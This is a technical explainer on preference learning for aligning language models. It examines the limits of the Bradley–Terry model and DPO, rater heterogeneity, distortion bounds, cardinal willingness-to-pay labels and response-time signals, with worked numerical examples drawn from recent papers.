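When no scores match the preferences, training settles on the closest Bradley–Terry model, and Pukdee and colleagues show that "closest" depends on how often the dataset compares each pair. The learned strengths therefore depend on who chose the comparisons as well as on what raters think. In the consistent ordering, where every true figure is 80%, the fitted predictions are:

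| Comparisons of A with C, for each comparison of A with B or B with C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 87% |
| 10 | 68% | 68% | 81% |

More data doesn't fix this. In a synthetic test with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model and on preferences that didn't, with the same best-fitting scores for both. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached these in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for those that didn't.

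They also identify a way of building datasets for which the model always holds. If one process writes the preferred responses and another writes the rejected ones, independently given the prompt, some set of scores reproduces the preferences exactly. A response's score is the log of the ratio of its probability under the first process to its probability under the second. Recipes such as AMD's, in which a large model's reasoning is preferred to a small model's, appear to meet this condition. The scores then measure how characteristic a response is of the large model, which may or may not reflect how good it is. Datasets in which someone edits the rejected response to produce the preferred one are less likely to fit the model, because the two responses are not independent.

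### When the network cannot express the right scores

DPO can fail even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, if the network can't represent the scores that determine them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example in which training with DPO on unlimited, noise-free data makes the policy worse.

Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which has the highest reward, less likely.

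Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first is better by 1, so at β = 1 DPO sets θ to about 1. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls to 0.85. If nearly all comparisons are instead between the first two responses, θ goes to about −0.5 and the average reward rises to 1.20. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model could not have lowered the average reward here, because the reward model scores the responses the policy actually gives.

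A more flexible policy would remove this error, unlike triangle-curl. Some of the error presumably remains at any practical model size, because there are vastly more possible responses than the billions of parameters in a language model.

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset. A penalty steers the offsets towards the part of the reward that would not have changed the RLHF solution anyway, leaving the policy to fit the rest. After training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, the researchers measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions:

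| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% |
| IPO | 31.7% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% |

The gain is large, but it doesn't show that limited expressiveness was DPO's problem. Free offsets for each response could also absorb mislabelled pairs.

### Two meanings of 60%

A preference probability of 0.6 can mean that every rater is unsure and would pick the first response six times in ten, or that 60% of raters are certain of the first response and 40% are certain of the second. With one label per rater, the two populations produce identical data, and DPO's target is log(0.6/0.4)/β for both. A developer might reasonably treat them differently, because the choice matters little in the first case, while in the second 40% of users clearly prefer the losing response.

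Pooling raters can also create triangle-curl where no individual rater has any. Suppose half the raters are indifferent between A, B and C, and the other half score them 6, 3 and 0. Both groups follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Together, 73% prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 75% prefer A to C, but a single set of scores that matches the first two figures predicts 88% for the third. The logistic function flattens out as score gaps grow, so averaging it over different people doesn't give another logistic function.

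The flattening also limits how much strong opinions can count. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% of raters prefer a response to the alternative by 1 unit of utility, and 30% strongly oppose it. If the opponents prefer the alternative by 10 units, the response's average utility relative to the alternative is −2.3. Yet about 51% of choices favour the response, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives it the higher score. Raising the opposition from 10 units to 1,000 barely changes that percentage, because those raters already choose the alternative almost every time.

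More generally, they show that if the differences between responses are normally distributed, the standard fit weights each rater by the variance of that rater's choices. On a single pair, the variance is 0.24 for a rater who splits 60/40 and 0.0099 for one who splits 99/1. The second rater has a much larger utility gap, 4.6 against 0.41, but after weighting it contributes only 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the first. So raters with strong, consistent preferences can have less influence on the scores than those with weak ones.

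### How bad can the average outcome be?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures the possible damage by distortion, which is the best average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over populations. Each rater's utility u lies between 0 and 1, and the rater prefers y to y′ with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y′))), where k sets how strongly the difference in utility affects the choice.

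If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited raters. This is about 2.5 at k = 5 and 5 at k = 10. The proof hides one valuable response among many. At k = 5, let 1% of raters give it a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the other 99% give it 0 and everything else 0.004. Every comparison then splits 50/50, so the data contain no clue to which response is special, though its average utility is 2.5 times that of the others.

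RLHF and DPO are equivalent in this analysis and have more than the minimum distortion. With no limit on KL divergence, their distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 6.4 at k = 5. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in k when most comparisons involve a response the reference policy almost never gives. The scores then mainly reflect how each response fares against that one and can misrank the responses the policy has to choose between. Nash learning, the approach behind the online methods described earlier, achieves the minimum for any reference policy and KL limit.

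These distortions are worst-case ratios, and the absolute differences in utility can be small. In the example with the hidden response, average utilities of 0.01 and 0.004 give a distortion of 2.5. The exponential result relies on a mismatch between the dataset and the reference policy, and it is unknown whether RLHF can do as badly without one.

Better data could overcome the limit. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise concludes that training towards the average reward requires extra information about the annotators. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many times the same person must judge the same pair on the same task. If the smallest difference in average utility is Δ, the necessary number of repeats grows only as log(1/Δ), although the most obvious estimator needs on the order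 of 1/Δ². But the repeats must be independent, and people asked the same question several times in a row will probably remember their first answer.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep one label per comparison and change the loss instead. Their sign estimator counts how many predictions match the rater's choice, regardless of how confident each prediction is. The exact count has no useful gradient, so in practice they use a smooth approximation and bring it closer to the exact count during training.

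The method assumes that raters' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. If they are, the majority prefers whichever response has the higher average utility, so scores that agree with majorities rank the responses correctly. The population with 30% strong opponents violates this assumption, and there the sign estimator would give the higher score to the response that the 51% prefer, just as the standard fit does.

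To test the sign estimator, the researchers simulated 200 people using survey answers from real respondents. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a utility function to each persona, so that the true average was known, and then generated single labels. Although the symmetry assumption did not hold in these data, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average utility vectors from 63° to 41° and disagreements with the true average preference from about 12% to 8% of pairs.

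That is a sizeable improvement, but the raters were simulated and the true utilities had the same linear form as the fitted model. The improvement was also measured in score errors, and a trained policy might not improve as much. For preference strength, the method has a more basic limitation because it recovers the order of the responses, or at most the direction of the utility vector, but not the vector's length. Developers therefore need other information to decide how far to move the policy.

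### When near-certain preferences make predictions unstable

Even where scores fit perfectly, strong preferences can make some predictions fragile. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain:

odds of A over B = (odds of A over C) × (odds of C over B)

Suppose A and B are both good responses, C is terrible, and the dataset compares each good response only with C. If 98% of raters prefer B to C, the odds of C over B are 1 to 49. Now 100 raters compare A with C, and the prediction for A over B depends on how many of them choose C:

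| Raters who prefer C to A | Observed share for A over C | Predicted share for A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99% | 67% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 40% |

If the true share is 99%, chance alone gives no dissenters 37% of the time, one dissenter 37% of the time and two 18% of the time. One or two careless raters can therefore decide which good response gets the higher score.

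Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, derive how fast the predicted probability of A over B changes with the probabilities of A over C and B over C. When those are 99% and 98%, the prediction changes by about 22 percentage points for each point of change in the probability of A over C. At 80% and 70%, it changes by about 1.5 points. The prediction is unstable when two strong preferences nearly cancel. If A beats C and C beats B, both by wide margins, the prediction is close to 100% and hardly changes.

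In their own example, two models fitted to the same data learn 99.99% and 98.01% for A over C. The first then predicts 99.5% for A over B and the second 50%. (They print 96% for the first, but their formula gives 99.5%.)

Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the same effect by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal was preferred to the second in 99% of examples. They varied the preference between the second and third, and never compared the first with the third. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the model's stated preferences from near 0 to near 1, but some of these jumps didn't occur where the formula predicts. A small β magnifies the raters' odds and could also cause jumps, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect.

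They conclude that developers must either accept this fragility or weaken the strongest preferences. IPO in effect weakens them. For example, say the data compare A and B only with C, raters prefer B to C 98% of the time, and β is 0.1. If the preference for A over C then rises from 98% to 99.99%, DPO's target gap between A and B grows from 0 to 53, but IPO's grows only from 0 to 0.2. The drawback is that A may really be much better than B, and IPO's target gap from these data would barely reflect it. Asking 100 raters to compare A with B directly would estimate that preference to within about five percentage points, whichever loss the developer uses.

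## Do binary choices reveal how strong a preference is?

Asking 100 people to compare two responses gives a good estimate of p, but it doesn't show how much it matters which response the model gives. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give two examples. In one pair, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both pairs, so p is close to 1 for both, and the choices don't show that the medical pair matters more.

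### Three meanings of strength

"Preference strength" can mean how reliably people choose one response over another, how much better that response is, or how strongly a rater says they prefer it. Reliability is the probability p that people choose the response, or the log-odds of p. Measuring how much better the response is, its utility difference, requires a scale on which one improvement of 10 is worth exactly as much as ten improvements of 1. Stated intensity is whatever the rater reports, such as "slightly better" or a number. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes that preference datasets increasingly record such levels.

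These can come apart, as some invented figures show:

| Pair | Share choosing the better response | Utility difference | What a rater might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response has a spelling error | 99% | Small | "Slightly better" |
| One response recommends a dangerous dose | 99% | Large | "Much better" |
| One of two long tax answers has a costly error that few readers notice | 55% | Large | "About the same" |

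In the tax example, raters split almost evenly because they can't see the difference, even though it matters. DPO's target depends on the log-odds, so DPO would barely move the policy on the tax pair and would treat the other two pairs alike. A developer who wants the most useful model overall needs to know the utility differences.

### Utility and noise

Economists often assume that a rater perceives each response's utility with some random error and picks the response that seems better. With the errors that lead to the Bradley–Terry model,

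p = σ(Δ/s)

where Δ is the utility difference and s is the scale of the noise. Doubling both leaves p unchanged, so choices can only reveal Δ/s. Analysts usually set s to 1 for convenience, but as Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, warns, being unable to measure the scale doesn't mean it doesn't exist.

This would be fairly harmless if s were the same for every pair, because β can absorb a common noise scale, as in Kruzhilov's analysis. But Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise vary between prompts, since people judge replies to an unclear request less consistently. An 80/20 split could then mean Δ = 1.39 with s = 1 on one prompt and Δ = 13.9 with s = 10 on another. Noise also varies between people. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains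 that the standard model scales up the preferences of a less noisy rater, so a rater with half the noise looks the same as one who cares twice as much.

Very strong preferences would be hard to measure even if the noise were the same everywhere. Suppose s = 1 and 99% of raters reject the spelling error, so that Δ = 4.6. If the medical difference is three times as large, about one rater in a million would choose the dangerous advice, and if it is five times as large, one in ten billion would. No survey could tell these rates apart, and in both cases a few careless clicks would outnumber the deliberate choices of the dangerous advice.

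*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares what different kinds of data reveal about a reward function when the data are unlimited. Choices with Bradley–Terry noise reveal the sizes of reward differences, because people make more mistakes when two options are close in reward, while noiseless choices reveal only the order. A perfectly consistent rater is therefore less informative about preference strength than one who makes mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but this depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

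Without an assumption about the noise, even the direction of a preference is uncertain. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that a person can choose x more than half the time even though y has the higher average utility. Suppose x seems better than y by 1 on 70% of occasions and worse by 6 on the other 30%. The person chooses x 70% of the time, but x is worse by 1.1 on average.

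That argument shows only what is possible. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also say that one of the most robust findings in psychology is that people choose correctly more often as the difference between the options grows. So p is probably a reasonable guide to which differences are larger within one kind of judgement. It is a much worse guide for comparing a pair about spelling with a pair about drug doses.

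Asking raters to choose between lotteries would avoid some of these problems. Skalse and colleagues point out that such choices determine utility differences up to a common scale. For example, a rater could choose between certainly fixing a spelling error and having a 1% chance of fixing a dangerous dose. If the rater finds the two equally good, fixing the dose is worth 100 times as much to them. Each answer is still a binary choice, but the options include probabilities, which ordinary preference data lack.

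### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm can always find the developer's preferred model if its data record only which response is better. Their argument needs just two models and two prompts. Suppose one prompt is a question about a drug dose and the other is a request for a letter to a friend. Model A gives the better dose advice, and model B writes the better letter.

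Suppose two companies must choose between these models. A medical service values the improvement in the dose advice at 100 and the improvement in the letter at 1, while a letter-writing service values them at 1 and 100. They agree about which reply to each prompt is better, so their datasets would be identical however many comparisons they labelled. Any algorithm that uses only the data must therefore return the same model to both companies, and that model is wrong for one of them.

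The theorem concerns a single developer's preferences, so it does not depend on disagreement among pooled raters. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. Model B wins two of them by 0.2 units of utility each, while model A wins the third by 100 because it corrects a critical medical error. Counting wins therefore favours B, even though A has the higher total utility.

The proof assumes that every label correctly records the better response. Skalse and colleagues' result implies that repeated labels with Bradley–Terry noise could distinguish the two companies, because raters would make fewer mistakes on the differences they value more. So the theorem alone doesn't rule out learning utility differences from p. Whitfill and Slocum's argument against this relies on the spelling and medical example, and on the fact that most datasets have only one label per pair.

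### When do prompts compete?

If training could set the reply to each prompt independently, the developer could take the dose advice from model A and the letter from model B. Both companies would then want the same model, and binary labels would be enough to find it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* makes this simplification, treating prompts one at a time and assuming the policy is flexible enough to be optimal on each. A developer who generates several replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score also needs only the order of the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that any transformation of the scores that keeps their order leaves that choice unchanged.

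The theorem therefore depends on a constraint that forces trade-offs between improvements on different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum restrict the choice to models that the network can represent and that stay close to the pretrained model. Limited capacity could plausibly force such trade-offs in a small network, but a large one could presumably learn both safe doses and correct spelling.

A shared limit on drift applies even to a policy that can represent anything. Suppose the reference policy gives a good and a bad reply half the time each on both prompts. The good reply is better by 4 on the dose prompt and by 0.4 on the letter prompt, and the policy can spend a total KL divergence of 0.62 across the two:

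| How the policy spends its drift | Good dose advice | Good letter | Total expected utility (maximum 4.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to utility difference | 98% | 60% | 4.17 |
| Equally | 87% | 87% | 3.84 |

The top row shows what the KL-penalised objective gives at β = 1 with the true utilities. With one label per pair, nothing makes DPO treat the two prompts differently, so, considered in isolation, they give the results in the bottom row. The policy then gives the bad dose advice 13% of the time instead of 2%.

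Developers often choose very small values of β, which weaken the penalty and should reduce the harm from treating prompts alike. But short training also imposes a limit on all pairs, because if training stops after one pass, every pair has had a similar amount of influence, even if some should have had more.

Whitfill and Slocum looked for competition between prompts by tracking the loss on 100 held-out pairs during an ordinary DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with, so training helped some prompts and hurt others. The harm may have been avoidable, since the model wasn't trained on these pairs and a better method or more data might have improved them all.

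### Putting a price on the difference

To measure utility differences directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for their willingness to pay. For each pair, labellers chose the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Dollar amounts can be compared across prompts, and $5 is worth five times as much as $1, at least if utility is proportional to money. On a five-point rating scale, a four-point difference need not be worth four times as much as a one-point difference.

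The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Five labellers supplied the amounts, though some of them valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. Each training pair has an amount from one labeller. On a small separate set, the labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

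Whitfill and Slocum print two examples. In one, a labeller assigned a value of 6.34 to replacing the reply "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error, with a proper explanation of common data structures. In the other, an improvement from one adequate explanation of the term "nuclear family" to another was valued at 0.13. This ordering is sensible, but it is only a sanity check.

They also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because the distribution of amounts has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. This is weak evidence, because the model describes how choices vary on a given pair and doesn't determine how large the differences are across a whole dataset.

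To train on the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum replace the DPO loss with

(βh − w)²

where w is the stated payment after rescaling. They call this cardinal DPO. It has the same form as Fisch and colleagues' regression on reward gaps, but w comes from a person instead of a reward model trained on binary choices. The target is h = w/β, so if the same labeller priced both examples, the target gap for the data structures pair is about 49 times the one for the nuclear family pair.

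The amounts also affect the earliest training steps. When h = 0, the slope of the cardinal loss is −2βw, so a pair with ten times the payment gets ten times the weight in the policy update, whereas DPO initially weights every pair equally.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that a two-stage version of the method always finds the developer's preferred model if the data cover every pair and the payments are accurate. This version first fits a reward model to the payments, then chooses the allowed policy with the highest average reward. Cardinal DPO reaches the same policy only under the conditions that make DPO equivalent to RLHF, including that the policy can take any form.

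This matters because limited capacity was one of the reasons for collecting payments. Exact payments would not have helped in the earlier example where DPO made a one-parameter policy worse. The comparison that dominates the data has a true difference of 1, so cardinal DPO would set the parameter to the same value as DPO. The guarantee for cardinal DPO therefore covers competition caused by a limit on drift, but not by limited capacity.

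### Three experiments

Whitfill and Slocum began with a case small enough for labellers to judge whole models. They took two models that differed on only three prompts and used a single number to set the mix between them. Labellers chose and priced the replies to each prompt, and stated which of the two models they preferred overall. A method was correct if it put more weight on a model the labeller considered at least as good as the other:

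| Method | All 401 cases | The 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal DPO | 90.27% | 91.67% |
| DPO | 83.29% | 33.33% |

The percentages in the last column add up to more than 100 because either answer was correct when the labeller was indifferent. That seems to have happened in 12 of the 48 cases, which leaves 32 where only cardinal DPO was right and 4 where only DPO was.

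With so few prompts and one adjustable number, DPO in effect picks the model that wins more prompts, while cardinal DPO picks the one with the larger total payment. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether adding up payments predicts people's overall choices better than counting wins. It does, although counting wins was already right in five cases out of six. But labellers had just priced three improvements, and could have made their overall choices by adding up those prices themselves. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the set-up and expanded one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference.

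Whitfill and Slocum next trained Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, on UltraFeedback pairs, using a reward model instead of people to supply the preferences. Cardinal DPO learned from the exact difference between the two rewards, while DPO learned only from which was higher. The same reward model then scored the trained models' replies to 1,000 held-out prompts. Cardinal DPO's improvement over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. It also ranked held-out pairs better, mainly those with medium and large reward differences.

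This is close to the best case for numerical labels, because the numbers contained no error and came from the same scale as the final test. It was also a bad case for binary labels, because noiseless labels lack even the information about preference strength that mistakes would provide. Whitfill and Slocum infer that numerical labels would work better even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many. Their figures suggest a fraction closer to a seventh, and only if people could give numbers as accurately as a reward model.

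The last experiment repeated the training on CardinalPrefs itself, with β = 0.1. The weights for importance, and the division into substance and style, came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
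| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO did no better on an unweighted count, slightly better on the important pairs and worse on style, as one would expect if it gives up some small improvements in exchange for larger ones. But the evidence is weak. Both methods favoured the preferred response barely more often than chance. The style percentages match 6 and 5 out of 9, so that comparison may involve very few pairs. On Arena-Hard, wins increased by 2.1 percentage points, or about ten of the benchmark's 500 prompts, which Whitfill and Slocum describe as almost 55% more wins.

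The results also varied a lot with β. At β = 0.01, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred response 65% of the time, compared with 50% for DPO. At β = 0.25, both did so only 34% of the time, well below chance. Cardinal DPO scored 4 to 28 points higher on the payment-weighted measure at all three settings of β, which is weak evidence that it does better but leaves the size of the improvement uncertain. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods were within half a point of each other.

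### Would people really pay that much?

The payments in the study were hypothetical, and people tend to overstate what they would pay when they don't have to. Whitfill and Slocum defend their approach by citing evidence that this bias is modest. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons of stated and real payments from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to real payment was 1.35, but a few very high ratios raised the mean to 2.60. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average overstatement of 21% across 77 studies.

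The bias is a problem because it grows with the amount. If every amount were overstated by 21%, rescaling the payments would remove the error. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, a stated $10 corresponds to about $10 in real money, but a stated $32.50 corresponds to only about $16. An improvement that appears to be worth 3.25 times as much as another is therefore really worth about 1.6 times as much. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias for more valuable products. The amounts for a single chatbot reply may usually be small enough to avoid most of this bias, but the method relies most on the largest amounts.

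To combine data from several labellers, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, so that a rich or generous labeller doesn't dominate. This works if everyone prices a similar mix of pairs. But if one labeller received mostly medical questions and another mostly requests for poems, the division would make the two sets look equally important.

It is also unclear whose willingness to pay matters. Under the instructions, labellers say what they would be happy to spend, but the theorem is about what the developer wants. A labeller might pay very little to correct medical advice that they will never use, even though the developer cares a great deal about the patient who will use it.

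### The case for binary labels

Binary labels don't require raters to share a scale. A strict rater and a generous one who agree about which reply is better give the same label, even if the prices they would give differ tenfold. Giving a number takes more effort, and *ResponseRank* notes that people also find it hard to judge how strong their own preferences are. The extra time may be small, since Whitfill and Slocum's labellers reported that adding a price took roughly 6–10% longer. But these were five hired labellers, some with previous experience, and large crowds might find pricing harder.

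Binary labels also contain more information about strength than the argument about single pairs suggests. In one set of simulations, *ResponseRank* trained a small network with the Bradley–Terry loss on just 50 comparisons between invented items with known utilities, then measured the correlation between the predicted and true sizes of the utility differences. A correlation of 0 means the network learned nothing about strength, and 1 is ideal. The correlation averaged between 0.50 and 0.53 across three ways of generating the choices, one of which had no noise.

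With noiseless labels, this information can't have come from the raters' mistakes. The researchers attribute such learning partly to smoothness, because a network tends to give similar items similar scores, so many comparisons together constrain how far apart the scores can be. This assumption was correct in the simulations, where the true utilities were smooth too. Human preferences may be less smooth, since changing one digit in a dose can turn good advice into dangerous advice.

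This kind of learning also does not determine how to weigh one prompt against another. If a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, it contains no information about how an improvement in a poem compares with an improvement in code. Ordinary preference data have this problem on nearly every prompt, because raters compare two replies to the same request. Any relative weighting of prompts must come from the assumption of equal noise or from the way the network generalises.

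A developer can also decide how much each kind of prompt counts relative to others without asking raters for numbers. Someone building a medical assistant already knows that medical prompts matter, so they can include more medical pairs or give them more weight in training. That would solve the problem of the two companies choosing between models A and B, at no extra labelling cost. It would not help within the medical pairs, where a misspelt drug name and a tenfold overdose would still count the same.

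## How can preference strength be measured?

A developer who wants training to treat a misspelt drug name and a tenfold overdose differently needs a strength for each pair. Asking raters what they would pay is one way to get it. The others use more judgements, a rating, the rater's behaviour or another model:

| Signal | What it measures | Extra cost | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among raters | How reliably people choose the response | Several judgements per pair | Mixes individual doubt with disagreement between people |
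| Stated rating | How strong the rater says the preference is | One more click | Raters and labelling companies use the scale differently |
| Response time | How quickly a rater decides | Almost nothing | Reading time, caution and carelessness |
| Reward model's score gap | What a model inferred from other labels | Training and running the model | Usually derives from binary choices |
| Model judge's probability | How confident the judge is | Running the judge | The judge's biases |

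### Asking more people

With n independent judgements, the share of raters who choose a response has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). At p = 0.8 this gives:

| Judgements per pair | Standard error | Chance that every rater picks the majority's choice | Judgements needed for 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 41% | 40,000 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.4% | 250,000 |
| 100 | 0.04 | Almost zero | 1,000,000 |

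Halving the error in a preference estimate takes four times as many judgements of the same pair. At p = 0.8, even 100 judgements leave the log-odds uncertain by about 0.25, which at β = 0.1 means an uncertainty of 2.5 in DPO's target gap of 13.9. At p = 0.99, a developer would need about 1,600 judgements to estimate the log-odds as precisely. Repeated judgements are therefore least useful for telling strong preferences apart, and most developers could only afford them for a small sample of pairs.

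Low agreement also doesn't mean that any rater's preference was weak. *Diverging Preferences* found that raters genuinely disagreed on 24% of the pairs in Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset and about 39% of those in MultiPref.

### Asking how much better

In several datasets, raters state the strength of their preference directly. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, with no option for a tie. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale for a larger dataset that includes code, science and 13 languages other than English. MultiPref's raters could choose a slight preference, a clear preference or a tie.

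| Dataset | Pairs | Raters per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 3–5 | 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 3–5 | 0.890 after filtering |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | 0.268 |

The last column is a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises large disagreements much more than small ones.

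Much of the high agreement in the filtered figures comes from the filter itself. For each pair, Nvidia's researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if these still differed by more than two points. The kappa of 0.878 also excludes pairs whose average rating rounded to zero. Raters agree about the winner in most of the remaining pairs, which is nearly enough for a high kappa on this scale. Two raters who always picked the same winner but chose the strength at random would have a kappa of about 0.8, so 0.878 is only weak evidence that people agree about strength.

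The original HelpSteer2 ratings went through a similar process. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that the labelling company also removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others, which helped raise kappa for helpfulness to 0.706. This removes careless raters, but it may also remove people whose preferences are unusual but sincere.

There is some evidence that the stated strengths carry information. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the helpfulness scores that raters gave the two responses separately. The same raters supplied both numbers in one sitting, which makes the correlation weaker evidence. Direct comparison was more sensitive than separate scoring. When two responses had equal helpfulness scores, raters still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time.

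A bigger problem is that "better" can mean different things in different parts of one dataset. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI managed the raters for general, science and code prompts, and another company, Translated, managed the multilingual raters. The Scale AI ratings cluster around "better" in one direction or the other, while the multilingual ratings cluster around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that Scale AI's training encouraged firmer judgements, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the responses differed less. If the training is the cause, a developer who uses the ratings unadjusted will give code more influence than Korean for no good reason.

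### Why fast choices suggest strong preferences

Raters may reveal how strong a preference is by how quickly they choose, without being asked. Most people choose quickly between a meal they love and one they hate, and slowly between two they like equally. The standard explanation in psychology is the drift-diffusion model, which describes people as accumulating noisy evidence as they decide.

Let Δ be the utility of the first response minus that of the second. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at a rate of Δ, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses the first response when the evidence reaches a boundary a, and the second when it reaches −a. A larger Δ makes the evidence reach the right boundary sooner and more reliably. In formulas,

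p = σ(2aΔ)

average decision time = a(2p − 1)/Δ

with an average time of a² when Δ = 0. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 1/(2a), so the drift-diffusion model makes the same predictions about choices and adds a prediction about time. With a = 1 and time in arbitrary units:

| Utility difference Δ | Share choosing the first response | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
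| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 99.99999% | 0.125 |

Choices hardly change between Δ = 4 and Δ = 8, but the decision time halves. Response times could therefore tell very strong preferences apart when even thousands of repeated choices cannot.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, brought this idea into interactive preference learning, where a program chooses which options to show a person next. They give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips alone don't show how much a customer dislikes each product, but a fast skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one. Rearranging the formula for decision time gives

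Δ/a = (2p − 1)/(average decision time)

and they used this ratio to fit a utility function across many pairs. In simulations based on three datasets of real human decisions, a program with a limited time budget identified the person's favourite option more reliably when it used response times as well as choices. The times added little for weak preferences, where choices already vary enough to be informative.

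In these formulas, a more cautious person has a higher a, and so decides more slowly and more consistently. At Δ = 1, raising a from 1 to 2 increases the average time from 0.76 to 1.93 and the share choosing the first response from 88% to 98%. Anyone looking only at the times would wrongly conclude that the more cautious person cares less. In principle, choices and times together can separate a from Δ, because the choices determine a × Δ and the ratio above gives Δ/a. But the model sets the noise in the evidence to 1 for everyone, so it still can't distinguish a person who cares more from one whose evidence is less noisy.

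Recorded times also include more than the decision. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that the time a person needs to take in the options is constant and known. This may be reasonable for pictures of snacks, but comparing two long answers about tax could take 60 seconds of reading and two seconds of deciding. A 5% error in the estimated reading time would then be larger than the whole decision time. Fatigue and boredom also affect recorded times, and a careless rater who always clicks after one second appears to have a strong preference in every comparison.

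### Losses that use response time

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss for data in which each pair may appear only once. Let c be 1 if the rater chose the first response and −1 otherwise, and let T̂ be a prediction of the average decision time for that pair. With a = 1, the obvious loss is

(c − ΔT̂)²

where Δ is now the utility difference predicted by the model in training. The average of c is 2p − 1, so the loss is lowest when Δ = (2p − 1)/T̂, as the drift-diffusion model requires. But any error in T̂ passes straight into Δ. If T̂ is 10% too high, Δ comes out 9% too low.

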